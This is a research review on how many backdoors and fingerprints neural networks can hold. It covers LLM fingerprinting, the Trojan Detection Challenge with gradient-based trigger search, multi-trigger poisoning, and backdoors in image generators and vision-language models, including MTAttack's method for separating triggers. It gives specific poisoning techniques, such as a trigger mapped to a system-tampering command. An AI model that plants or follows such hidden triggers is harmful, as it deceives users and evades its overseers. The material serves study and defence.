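The figures in the table don't measure spare capacity. Most of these models had no other task. Tan and colleagues did start from trained models, but when they updated all the parameters, the random sequences could overwrite what the models had learned. The figures count the stored bits without subtracting what the model lost. A model that has already learned a great deal may have much less than 3.6 bits per parameter to spare.

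The stored facts also differ from data written into the last bits of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' parameters to 8 bits and found no loss of capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The facts must therefore depend on the parameters' coarse values.

In most of these experiments, storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead looks for the narrowest transformer that memorizes N items perfectly. The necessary width grows only with the logarithm of N, so the paper fits a formula for width rather than giving a single number of bits per parameter.

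### Data mix and training time

The mix of training data can also make a language model's capacity look smaller than it is. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, using seven tokens of junk for every useful one. Although the models still saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored only one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, the loss shrank to a factor of two. The token doesn't make the model larger, so most of the missing capacity was already there. Showing the models each fact 1,000 times also helped, reducing the loss to a factor of 1.3 compared with models that saw each fact 100 times without junk.

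Short training has a similar effect. In the experiments of Song and Ye, the number of passes through the data that a model needed to learn 99% of its labels was about

12.07 × e^(11.1f),

where f is the information in the labels as a share of the model's capacity. A model that has to fill a tenth of its capacity needs about 37 passes, and one that has to fill half needs about 3,100. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 passes would see failures from about 40% of capacity onwards and could easily mistake that point for saturation. Tan and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. Their readings after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000, and they were still rising slowly at the end.

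Existing memories can make new ones easier to add. Nguyen and colleagues found that models needed fewer presentations to memorize strings learned later in training. When the researchers replaced all the strings halfway through, the models learned the new set much faster than the first, and the largest single-layer model memorized some new strings after one presentation. It also forgot the old set. The researchers then restored the old weights in the layers that store associations and kept the new weights elsewhere. The combined model recalled the old strings better than chance, so the new training had overwritten them mainly in those layers.

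If backdoors behave in the same way, each one could need fewer poisoned examples as a network acquires more. Al Mamun and colleagues observed the opposite, since longer messages required more versions of each artificial image. The two findings are compatible if the advantage disappears as a network fills up. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the number of presentations per string eventually stopped falling, and it stopped earlier in smaller models.

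## Thousands of trigger-response pairs in language models

A company that shares a language model's parameters may later want to know whether an online service is running a copy without permission. The company usually can't inspect the service's parameters, but it can send prompts and read the answers. So before sharing the model, the company trains it to give a particular response to a secret prompt. If the service gives that response to the secret prompt, it is probably running the company's model.

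A fingerprint is a secret prompt paired with a response that the model does not otherwise give. It is also a backdoor, with the prompt as the trigger and the response as the target. Only its purpose is unusual, since the model's owner plants it.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that owners need many fingerprints because each may work only once, since a service can block a prompt after the owner reveals it as evidence. An owner who gives every customer a separately marked copy needs even more. If three customers compare their copies and suppress answers that differ, the owner needs about 500 fingerprints per copy to reliably identify one of those customers. Earlier methods had embedded at most a few hundred.

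### Sensible but unusual responses

A service could filter out prompts that look like gibberish, so Nasery and colleagues use natural ones. They take one of the 10,000 most common English words, have a Llama model write a sentence that starts with it, and use 16 tokens of the result as the prompt.

Earlier methods paired such prompts with a random token. Nasery and colleagues instead use what they call Perinucleus sampling, after the region around a cell's nucleus. For any prompt, the original model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The method has three steps:

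1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches 80%. These tokens form the nucleus.
3. Pick one of the next three tokens at random as the response.

One prompt, for example, breaks off after "play a vital role". Most writers would continue with "in", but the fingerprint's response is "as enzymes in the body". One random-response fingerprint follows a sentence about proteins with a statement about Le Corbusier's architecture. The original model gives Perinucleus tokens probabilities below 20%, with an average of 1.4%.

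The random choice among three tokens protects against false accusations. Another model's responses don't depend on the owner's choices, so it matches each one with a probability of at most one third, and all ten out of ten with a probability of at most 1 in 59,049. The random choice also means that a general rule such as "answer slightly unusually" would be right at most a third of the time. With 4,096 fingerprints, the fingerprinted model gave the right response to 99.3% of the prompts, so it must have learned something specific about most of them.

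### Keeping the model close to the original

Training on thousands of odd responses could change the model in other ways, so Nasery and colleagues add two safeguards. After each training step, they pull the parameters most of the way back:

new parameters = 0.25 × (parameters after the step) + 0.75 × (original parameters).

This has the same effect as penalising the squared distance from the original model. Text generated by the original model also makes up a quarter of the training data, so that training rewards the model for continuing to write as it did before.

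Clean accuracy here is the average score on six benchmarks, which cover exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Adding 24,576 fingerprints to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, did not significantly lower this score. When the responses to English prompts were random tokens, the score fell significantly after 256 fingerprints.

With 1,024 fingerprints, the choice of responses mattered more than the safeguards:

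| Responses to English prompts | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Fingerprints that survived further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Nasery and colleagues show the original model's score as a line in a graph but don't state the number, so the table is better for comparing methods than for measuring the total loss. For three other models (Gemma 9B, Mistral 7B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama), they report a loss of about 5% of the original score. They consider this small, but if the original score were 60, it would be a loss of three points, which exceeds a tolerance of one point.

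The largest number tested was 24,576, so it is only a lower bound on how many fingerprints the model can hold. Clean accuracy may also be a poor measure of saturation with this kind of training. As the number of fingerprints grows, the fingerprinted model gives the correct responses a lower average probability, because the safeguards limit how much the parameters change. An owner who kept adding fingerprints might therefore see the responses become unreliable before the benchmark score fell.

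Smaller models did about as well. Nasery and colleagues put up to 8,192 fingerprints into Llama models with one and three billion parameters, and benchmark scores again fell only slightly. If storage were the constraint, performance should have dropped at far fewer fingerprints in the smallest model than in the largest.

The score also stayed high for much longer responses, provided that only the first token was unusual. Nasery and colleagues chose that token and let the original model complete the response with its most probable continuation. Unrelated English sentences, by contrast, lowered the score sharply. Given the first token, the original model would already have produced the rest, so a long response of this kind requires hardly any more storage than a short one.

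### Why 256 responses can't fill eight billion parameters

The early loss with random responses might look like a full model, but the amount of information involved is far too small. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a token drawn at random carries log₂ 128,256, or about 17 bits. For 256 responses, that makes

256 × 17 = 4,352 bits,

which is about 0.0000005 bits for each of the eight billion parameters. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, a model of this size could store 16 billion bits, more than three million times as much.

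The model must also recognise the prompts. If it had to store all 16 tokens of each prompt, and these were also random, each fingerprint would need 17 × 17 = 289 bits. All 256 fingerprints would need about 74,000 bits, which is still less than 0.00001 bits per parameter. English sentences would need fewer bits because they are partly predictable.

These comparisons with an empty model are not conclusive by themselves, because a trained model may have little spare capacity left. But the same model learned more information without the same damage. Anyone with the original model could narrow each Perinucleus response down to three tokens, so each fingerprint carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The 4,096 fingerprints with a 99% success rate therefore carry about 6,500 bits in total. If the model also learned nearly all of the 24,576 fingerprints, it stored about 39,000 bits, nine times as much as the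 256 random responses contain.

Nasery and colleagues also tested random-token prompts paired with random-token responses. With 1,024 fingerprints, these prompts reduced benchmark scores less than any other prompts they tried, even though the responses alone contained about 17,400 bits. The damage therefore depends on combining an ordinary prompt with an improbable response.

Nasery and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer an English sentence with a random token requires large changes to the model. The original model gives that token almost no probability after the sentence, so training has to raise it above all the sensible continuations. The computations that process a sentence about proteins also process other text about proteins, so a large change to them affects that text too. A Perinucleus token already ranks fairly high, so training doesn't have to raise its probability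 as much. A string of random tokens does not resemble ordinary text, so the model can learn an arbitrary response to it without much effect on its other behavior.

Their other measurements support this account. As they raised the threshold from 80%, making the responses less probable, the benchmark score hardly changed until the threshold passed 90%, then dropped sharply. Widening the choice from three tokens to ten also made little difference, but much wider choices, which come close to picking a token at random, lowered the score. The safeguards also fit this account, since they added 12.3 points for random responses, which need large changes, but only 3.1 for Perinucleus responses.

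Al Mamun and colleagues' small digit classifier likewise held more digits when the triggers were artificial images than when they were patches on ordinary pictures. In both cases, the network had room for more backdoors when the triggers looked unlike its usual inputs.

### How free the owner's choice is

For each of the 24,576 backdoors, the owner can choose the target only from a few unusual continuations of the sentence, and can't make a prompt about proteins produce a computer command. These backdoors offer less choice than random-response fingerprints, whose targets could be any token. The model can also hold many fingerprints with freely chosen targets if the owner accepts strange-looking prompts.

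A fingerprint also has a narrower trigger than most backdoors because the trigger is one complete prompt, like the artificial images that encode data in a classifier. When Nasery and colleagues placed other instructions around the prompts, as an online service might do, the success rate of 4,096 fingerprints fell from 99% to 54%. When they included such instructions in training, the success rate was 98.6%. The model can therefore learn thousands of triggers that work in more than one context, but only if the training examples include that variation.

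### Fingerprints after further training

Nasery and colleagues tested whether fingerprints last by fine-tuning the fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. When Llama-3.1-8B held 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% of them survived, or about 4,900. Adding more fingerprints lowered the percentage that survived but increased the total.

The fingerprints that disappeared tended to have started with a lower probability in the fingerprinted model. This explains the pattern in the last column of the table, where the safeguards improve the benchmark score but make the fingerprints easier to erase. The safeguards keep the model close to the original, so a smaller change is enough to undo the new responses. Unexpectedly, with 1,024 fingerprints, more survived in the smaller models than in the larger one.

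*PREE* (2025) reports the opposite trend with another method. Llama 3 8B returned 93% of 250 fingerprints and 96% of 500. After fine-tuning on 52,000 Alpaca examples, 53% of the smaller set remained, compared with 89% of the larger set. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with 59% and 92%. Adding fingerprints therefore does not always lower their survival rate. A larger set may mean more training on fingerprints of the same style, which could strengthen them all, but these results alone are not enough to confirm that explanation.

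In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) argue that all fingerprints based on fixed prompts and responses are fragile. Further training, a new system prompt or rounding the parameters to save memory often makes them undetectable. They instead use one broad trigger, such as any prompt in French. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two groups at each step, and the model learns to favour one group when it writes French. The owner collects many French answers and checks whether the favoured tokens appear more often than expected by chance.

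With 1,000 prompts, the owner could detect this fingerprint in every setting that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed the same in two models and fell from 63% to 62% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on a French benchmark fell by one to three points across the three models, so the fingerprint may mostly harm performance on the inputs that the trigger covers. The smallest model also lost six points on a coding test, a drop that isn't visible in the average.

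By the usual count, this model has one backdoor and Nasery and colleagues' model has 24,576, but the single backdoor affects far more of its model's output. Later research has generally aimed for sturdier fingerprints rather than more of them. *From Bits to Beliefs* (September 2026) compares its method with five others and still uses Nasery and colleagues' method as the one designed for large numbers of fingerprints.

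### A thousand triggers for a hundred strings

Two years before these fingerprints, organisers of a contest had already put many triggers with longer targets into language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes the contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose participants had to find the triggers hidden in a model. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.)

The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. One trigger was an innocent sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, and its target was a command that tampers with a computer's system files. Participants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the other 800 triggers.

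The challenge shows that a model can hold many planted links, but not how they affect its other performance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest and its results but reports no success rate for the planted triggers and no benchmark scores from before and after the insertion. The organisers' abstract has no benchmark scores either. Without these numbers, 1,000 links cannot be treated as a saturation point, or as a lower bound on capacity at any stated tolerance for lost performance or failed triggers.

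Storage was clearly not the limit. Choosing one of 100 targets takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so matching 1,000 triggers to their targets takes about 6,600 bits. Storing the 100 strings adds to this, but a model with 1.4 billion parameters can store far more.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The participants easily found inputs that produced the targets, but these were not the planted triggers. Most of the leading teams used a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts with any string of tokens and estimates, for each position, which replacement tokens would make the target more probable. It then tests a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

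*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes the winning entry on the smaller model. The team could produce every target, and after tuning the search they needed 17 seconds on average to force an output. Their official score for producing the targets was close to 100%, but their score for recovering the planted triggers, measured by overlapping sequences of words, was about 17%. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers scored 14% to 17%, so the search had found practically nothing about the planted triggers.

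Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes this gap to the enormous number of possible token strings and conjectures that the gap widens as models grow. If many strings produce the same target, finding one of them does little to identify the string the organisers used.

Most of the planted triggers weren't the best triggers for their own targets. Straznickas and colleagues started searches at the planted triggers to see whether they could find better ones nearby. In the final version of the smaller model, they found no improvement for about 33% of the triggers, compared with only 5.5% in an earlier version. The share rose because the organisers had trained the final models to resist such searches.

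The unintended triggers, like the computed image triggers of Abad and colleagues, may not use the planted backdoors, since such a search can also force many outputs from a model with no planted backdoors. Running the same search on the original Pythia model, with the same targets, would show how much easier inserting the backdoors made it to find these triggers.

The backdoors may be connected, because Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for a different target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They wonder whether training created an internal structure linking the backdoors. For example, one part of the mechanism might detect that one of the planted strings should follow, while another part selects the string. A search starting from any planted trigger would then only need to change the selection. In that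 case, the thousand backdoors would share part of their machinery and would not be causally independent. But the team noticed the effect only in the final models, so the extra training against searches may have produced it.

### Similar triggers reinforce each other

Later experiments with fewer triggers show how unintended triggers can arise. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two to three billion parameters to misclassify texts that contained "James Bond", "Martin King" or "Paris France". Each trigger had 150 poisoned examples. Success rates differed by no more than two percentage points between models with all three triggers and models with only one, and the error rate on texts without triggers stayed near 20%.

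Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the model. The experiment can't establish this, because all three triggers had the same target label, so the model didn't have to tell them apart.

Their next experiment in fact shows triggers merging. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers, which the model represented either very similarly or less similarly. They then tested parts and variations of the original trigger:

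| Phrase in the test | Trained on "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "James" and "Bond" with 20 tokens between them | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

The full trigger worked equally well in all three cases, but the very similar triggers made the incomplete versions much more effective. Extra poisoned examples can't explain this, since the less similar triggers also came with extra examples. The model seems to have learned a broad trigger that covers the whole group. This helps an attacker who wants many phrases to produce one result, but an owner who wanted separate responses to "James Bond" and a similar phrase would have to keep the model from merging the two.

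### Eight behaviours instead of fixed responses

Changing the style or language of everything the model writes is a different task from producing a stored response. Bouger and colleagues tested this with their eight backdoors for language, tone, fixed sentences and letter case. Each backdoor that they added had about 512 poisoned texts. The Gaperon models already contained the two language backdoors, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six to those models. They measured the effect on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, among other benchmarks:

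| Model | Backdoors added | MMLU before | MMLU after | Backdoors weakly learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 8 | 74.7 | 70.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 8 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 2 |
| Gaperon, 8B | 6 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 1 |
| Gaperon, 1B | 6 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 3 |

The Qwen models lost about five and six points. Bouger and colleagues blame the additional training on web text and not the backdoors, because a control model trained on clean text scored just as low. However, the control started from the model that already had the backdoors, so it can't separate the two causes. The large gain in the bigger Gaperon model is better evidence for their explanation, since it suggests that the web text alone can move scores by several points. Training the original Qwen models on the same text without any triggers would settle the matter. (The smallest Gaperon model scores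 no better than guessing, so its result says nothing about the cost.)

The smaller models also failed to learn some backdoors properly, mostly those that change the letter case. Llama 3.2 1B had trouble with both the uppercase and lowercase backdoors, yet Nasery and colleagues put thousands of fingerprints into a Llama model of the same size. The difficulty was probably due to the short training of only 50 steps and to the behaviour itself. To pass the test, the model had to keep an entire continuation in upper or lower case, which is harder than producing one token.

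For other behaviours, a backdoor can use abilities the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined triggers that switch a model's output to another language. These triggers activated many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) as ordinary writing in that language. A backdoor that switches the output to French therefore needs only a link between the trigger and the model's existing ability to write French, and that link takes little storage.

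Backdoors that share an ability can also affect each other, which may be why removing the German backdoor suppressed the French one. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models might instead have learned to ignore such phrases. To test this, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, although removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. Similar triggers therefore can't be the only reason these backdoors interfere.

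## Similar targets interfere: image generators and vision-language models

When backdoors have different targets, a network that cannot tell two triggers apart may respond to both but give the wrong output. Models that draw or describe pictures are useful for studying this because experimenters can choose targets that are close in meaning, such as two painters' styles, or far apart, such as a teapot and a whale.

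### Up to 32 backdoors in a text encoder

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model uses them to turn random noise into a picture. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) put up to 32 backdoors into the encoder alone. Each trigger was an unusual character, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". The target was either a fixed description that replaced the whole prompt, such as "A white teapot", or an attribute added to the prompt, such as "pixel art style".

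Whole-prompt backdoors became weaker as their number grew, while attribute backdoors stayed about equally strong. Each backdoor had 32 poisoned examples in every training step, regardless of how many others there were, so a shortage of examples can't explain the decline. Struppek and colleagues conclude that replacing whole prompts has a stronger effect on the encoder. The 32 whole-prompt triggers still led to different targets. When the researchers used the encoder for image search and entered the same query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, each search returned pictures close to that trigger's target.

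The steady results for attributes are only weak evidence that similar targets do not interfere, even though the 35 possible attributes include eight painters' styles and four colours of long hair. The score measures how close the encoded prompt is to the correct one, and prompts that differ only in "red hair" and "black hair" have similar encodings, so an encoder that mixed up the two could still score well.

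According to *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026), a backdoor in a text encoder also distorts the encoding of concepts close to its target, even in prompts without a trigger. This gives a reason to expect backdoors with similar targets to interfere, since they would distort the encoding of the same concepts. Average image quality over ordinary prompts could miss this damage, because few of those prompts involve the affected concepts.

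### Ten triggers, but perhaps only two targets

In *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) split each backdoor between the generator's text encoder and its diffusion model. When the prompt contains a trigger, the altered encoder replaces the first vector of the encoded prompt with one in which every entry is 2. The altered diffusion model draws the target when it receives this vector. Either part behaves normally when paired with a clean version of the other.

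They used two kinds of target, a particular cartoon image and pictures in the style of Van Gogh. With one backdoor, triggered by a lookalike letter, the results were as follows:

| | No backdoor | Cartoon | Van Gogh style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real pictures (FID, lower is better) | 17.12 | 17.77 | 17.99 |
| Match between picture and prompt (higher is better) | 26.85 | 26.24 | 26.49 |
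| Backdoor performance | – | 0.944 similarity to the cartoon (1 is identical) | 94.2% success |

To test capacity, Jiang and colleagues increased the number of backdoors to ten, first with each kind of target separately and then with both kinds in one model. They report "only a slight decrease" in both ordinary and backdoor performance. They plot averages, so the results don't show whether one backdoor did much worse than the others.

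The test is also easier than one with ten different targets. Jiang and colleagues call the backdoors independent because each has its own trigger, but they describe only one cartoon, one style and one mark. If all ten triggers produced the same mark, the encoder had to learn ten triggers but the diffusion model only one response. The mixture would need a second mark and a second response. A test with ten triggers and one or two targets provides little evidence about whether the model could hold ten different cartoons or ten painters' styles.

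### Protecting different objects and similar faces

Backdoors can also protect photographs from misuse. Anyone with a few photos of a person or a pet can fine-tune an image generator to draw that subject in new scenes, usually by linking the subject to a made-up word such as "sks". In one method of protection, the company plants a backdoor in the generator before releasing it, and the backdoor survives fine-tuning on the protected photos. A user who trains on photos of a protected dog and asks for a "sks dog" then gets a picture of a rabbit. Fine-tuning on other photos mostly removes the backdoor, so other users get the subject they want.

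To make the backdoor last, the company includes the user's likely fine-tuning task in its own training. The model then does well on that task with the protected photos before the user fine-tunes it, so the user's training changes the model little.

In 2025, researchers tested how many subjects one model could protect with backdoors. They protected a dog, a backpack and a toy, first in separate models and then together in one. They scored how closely the generated pictures matched the replacement object, with 1 being a perfect match. The scores were 0.94, 0.82 and 0.97 in the separate models and 0.91, 0.78 and 0.92 in the combined one. The researchers suggest that the backdoors compete for shared parameters. But if the combined model trained for the usual 300 steps, each backdoor also got only about a third of the training, which could lower the scores too.

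They then protected five faces in one model, using the same made-up word and the same replacement, Superman, for all five. The generated pictures scored 0.95–0.97 for similarity to Superman, and their similarity to the real person fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55.

Protection remained stable as the researchers added subjects from different categories, but declined mildly when they added many from one category, such as faces. Ordinary use of unprotected photos changed little in either case. The researchers gave exact scores only for three objects and five faces, and plotted curves for larger sets. The curves are enough to compare the two kinds of set, but not to identify a precise saturation point.

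The researchers attribute the decline to similar faces competing for the same part of the model's internal representation. If all the protected faces had the same replacement, as in the five-face test, mistaking one for another is a less likely cause, because the model would still produce Superman. But the model must also distinguish protected faces from everyone else's, which gets harder as the protected faces fill more of the space of possible faces.

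*Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) reports a similar contrast in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Some backdoors made CLIP's text encoder treat particular names as a neutral phrase such as "a person", and others made its image encoder treat particular faces as an average face. An attack that tests whether CLIP still recognises someone never succeeded against the altered text encoders, but it succeeded more often against the altered image encoders as the number of faces grew. Names may be easier to use as triggers because a name is the same few letters each time, whereas a face looks different depending on the angle and light.

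Backdoors that target faces can interfere less than this. The ten celebrity backdoors that Zehavi and colleagues made by editing weights barely affected one another, because each used a direction perpendicular to the others. Ordinary training does not guarantee perpendicular directions.

### The right response to the wrong trigger

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) planted several backdoors in three such models by adding poisoned examples to their fine-tuning data. The triggers covered the whole picture, and the targets were captions about Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Hillary Clinton and Taylor Swift. Given a triggered picture of a man jumping, for example, a model might describe Musk in a Tesla factory.

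Apart from the success rate, they measured a confusion rate, the share of triggered pictures for which the model wrote a caption that belonged to a different trigger. This separates backdoors that do nothing from backdoors that respond to the wrong trigger. The results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with seven billion parameters, on the Flickr-30K collection of captioned photos were as follows, with success and confusion in percent:

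| Triggers | Success, 1 target | Success, 2 targets | Confusion, 2 targets | Success, 4 targets | Confusion, 4 targets | Clean caption score, 4 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sine wave, shifted | 93 | 51 | 45 | 28 | 69 | 65.2 |
| Different reflections | 98 | 68 | 29 | 48 | 50 | 65.5 |
| Different Hello Kitty pictures | 100 | 95 | 5 | 92 | 7 | 68.1 |
| Noise optimised separately (VL-Trojan) | 100 | 95 | 5 | 92 | 8 | 66.1 |
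| Noise optimised jointly (MTAttack) | 100 | 98 | 2 | 98 | 2 | 68.8 |

The sine-wave triggers show the problem most clearly. A model that detects a trigger but cannot tell which one it is has to guess, so it should be right about half the time with two targets and a quarter of the time with four. The measured rates were 51% and 28%. With four targets, the model still wrote one of the planted captions for 97% of triggered pictures, so the backdoors were still present. The two nearly identical checkerboard triggers in Li and colleagues' image classifiers failed in the same way.

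Such confusion is likely because these models usually reuse a public vision encoder, which turns the picture into internal features, without training it further. If two triggers produce overlapping features, the rest of the model has little information to tell them apart, no matter how many parameters it has. VL-Trojan's noise is designed to separate triggered pictures from clean ones, but not to separate pictures with different triggers.

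With four targets, randomly cropping the training pictures reduced the success rate of VL-Trojan's triggers from 92% to 33% and raised confusion from 8% to 67%. The model still recognised almost every triggered picture as triggered, but it no longer reliably distinguished between the triggers.

A low success rate can also come from weak triggers rather than interference. In another model, Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan's triggers had a 41% success rate and a 46% confusion rate with four targets. But they worked only 4% of the time with a single target, so they were poor triggers for that model even without interference.

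### Two constraints that separate triggers

MTAttack optimises all triggers together before poisoning begins. For N triggers, there are N + 1 groups of pictures, one for each trigger and one for clean pictures. Each group has a prototype, a vector that represents the group in the vision encoder's feature space. The method adjusts the triggers and prototypes under two constraints.

The first constraint separates the groups. Let s(i, k) be the cosine similarity between a picture with trigger i and the prototype of group k, where group 0 is the clean one. The training penalty for the picture is

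−log [ e^s(i,i) / (e^s(i,0) + e^s(i,1) + ... + e^s(i,N)) ].

The fraction in brackets is large when the picture is closer to its own prototype than to the others. With four triggers, it is 1/5 if the picture is equally similar to all five prototypes. If the picture points exactly towards its own prototype and is perpendicular to the other four, the fraction rises to e / (e + 4), or about 0.40, which lowers the penalty.

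The second constraint penalises the squared distance between each triggered picture and its own prototype. This gathers a trigger's pictures into a compact cluster, like one that photos of one real object would form. Fine-tuning then links each cluster to a caption.

Wang and colleagues tested each constraint alone, using LLaVA-1.5, four targets and COCO, another collection of captioned photos:

| | Success | Confusion | Clean caption score |
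|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 98.78% | 1.23% | 127.82 |
| Clustering only | 98.48% | 1.50% | 129.21 |
| Both | 99.43% | 0.58% | 129.37 |

Either constraint alone removes most of the confusion, and using both roughly halves what is left. The experiments include no result for the same method with neither constraint. The nearest comparison is VL-Trojan, which had 92.38% success, 7.43% confusion and a caption score of 126.96, but its triggers differ in other ways too. The experiments also lack a caption score for a model without backdoors, so they can't show how much the backdoors reduce clean performance.

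Wang and colleagues kept four triggers fixed and trained Qwen2.5-VL to link them to new sets of captions about road signs, harmful behaviour and websites. Average success was between 94.6% and 96.8% for these sets and the original one about people. This is good evidence that an attacker can choose the targets freely without changing the triggers. The website captions were all short invitations to visit a page and differed mainly in which page they named, so the result also suggests that similar targets cause little confusion when the triggers are distinct.

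How far apart the triggers can be depends partly on how visible they are. The default limit let a trigger change each colour value by up to 24 steps out of 255. When Wang and colleagues lowered the limit, confusion in Qwen2.5-VL rose from 4.3% to 8.6% at 20 steps and 7.4% at 16 steps. The feature space may have room for many more clusters, but faint noise may not be able to move a picture into them.

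### Similarity matters more than number, up to eight

The preprint version of *MTAttack* (2025) includes a test with eight targets. Each trigger had 800 poisoned pictures whether there were two, four or eight targets, so fewer examples per trigger can't explain any decline. In LLaVA-1.5, going from four targets to eight raised confusion from 1.9% to 3.2% on Flickr-30K and from 0.6% to 2.1% on COCO. Over this small range, the similarity of the triggers matters far more than their number. With four targets, changing the triggers moved confusion on Flickr-30K from 2% to 69%.

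Clean caption scores were also lower with eight targets than with four, falling from 68.8 to 66.9 on Flickr-30K and from 129.4 to 125.6 on COCO. But the total number of poisoned pictures also doubled, from 3,200 to 6,400, so the extra poisoned pictures, rather than a lack of room for the backdoors, may have caused the drop.

The image-generator experiments are compatible with this result but test it less directly. Protective backdoors for different objects stayed stable while those for similar faces weakened, but the two sets also differ in ways other than similarity. Jiang and colleagues' ten triggers probably shared their targets, in which case confusion between triggers would hardly have shown up.

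Even the strongest of these results are averages, which can hide a weak backdoor. Eight backdoors with an average success rate of 96.8% could include one that works only about 75% of the time, which would fail an 80% threshold. A table of how often each trigger produces each target would show whether the errors are spread evenly or come from one pair of similar triggers. In the second case, redesigning one trigger might remove most of the errors, and the network would have room for more backdoors than the average suggests.

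## Storing whole extra tasks in one network

The backdoors in the experiments so far produced labels, phrases, captions or changes of style. A backdoor can also hold a whole skill, such as reading house numbers, where the right output depends on everything in the input. A skill should take up far more of a network than a label does, and a few experiments give an idea of how much more.

### A key that rearranges the weights

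Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one image classifier to do up to four tasks with the same weights. The network performs a public task when its weights are in their normal order. A secret key specifies how to shuffle the weights within each layer, and the shuffled network performs another task.

The network learns all the tasks together. At each step, the unshuffled network processes some public examples, the shuffled network processes some secret ones, and the errors on both determine how each weight changes. Because a weight has a different position in each arrangement, the tasks can't share features (internal pattern detectors). Training has to find a value for each weight that works in all its positions.

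Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and four collections of pictures. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, in percent:

| Task | Separate network | Four tasks in one | Separate network, all weights shared | Four tasks in one, all weights shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45 | 93.83 | 93.35 | 90.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14 | 74.89 | 68.22 | 65.81 |
| House numbers | 97.94 | 97.73 | 97.87 | 96.75 |
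| Traffic signs | 97.61 | 97.52 | 97.83 | 97.11 |

The two pairs of columns differ in how the network rescales its internal signals. In the first pair, the network keeps a small separate set of rescaling parameters for each key, so each task has a little capacity of its own. The second pair uses a method that needs no separate parameters.

If each task may lose up to one percentage point of accuracy, all four tasks fit in the first version. When all four share everything, only the traffic-sign task stays within that limit. Guo and colleagues also trained every pair of tasks with everything shared, and no task lost more than a point. By this standard, the saturation point is two or three tasks, although accuracy on the two CIFAR tasks varied by a point or two between runs.

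In another experiment, they trained up to ten keys on the same task, again with separate rescaling parameters. With ten keys, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. It fell further in ResNet-18, a smaller network. Each of the ten arrangements was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 compressed to a tenth of its parameters, as if each had its own 2.5 million or so parameters. A single arrangement could have done the job of all ten, so this experiment shows how much capacity a skill takes up when it can't reuse anything the network has already learned.

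The result is evidence about the weights only if the key is short, because a shuffle can itself encode a skill. Guo and colleagues rearranged the weights of a network trained only on CIFAR-100 to match those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without any training on that task. The order of a million weights can encode about 18.5 million bits, which is more than enough for a skill. A few hundred bits are too few, so with a short key the skill must be in the weights.

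This result also makes a hidden task harder to detect, since a network without one may still have a rearrangement that performs the suspected task fairly well. Guo and colleagues prove that deciding whether a good enough rearrangement exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

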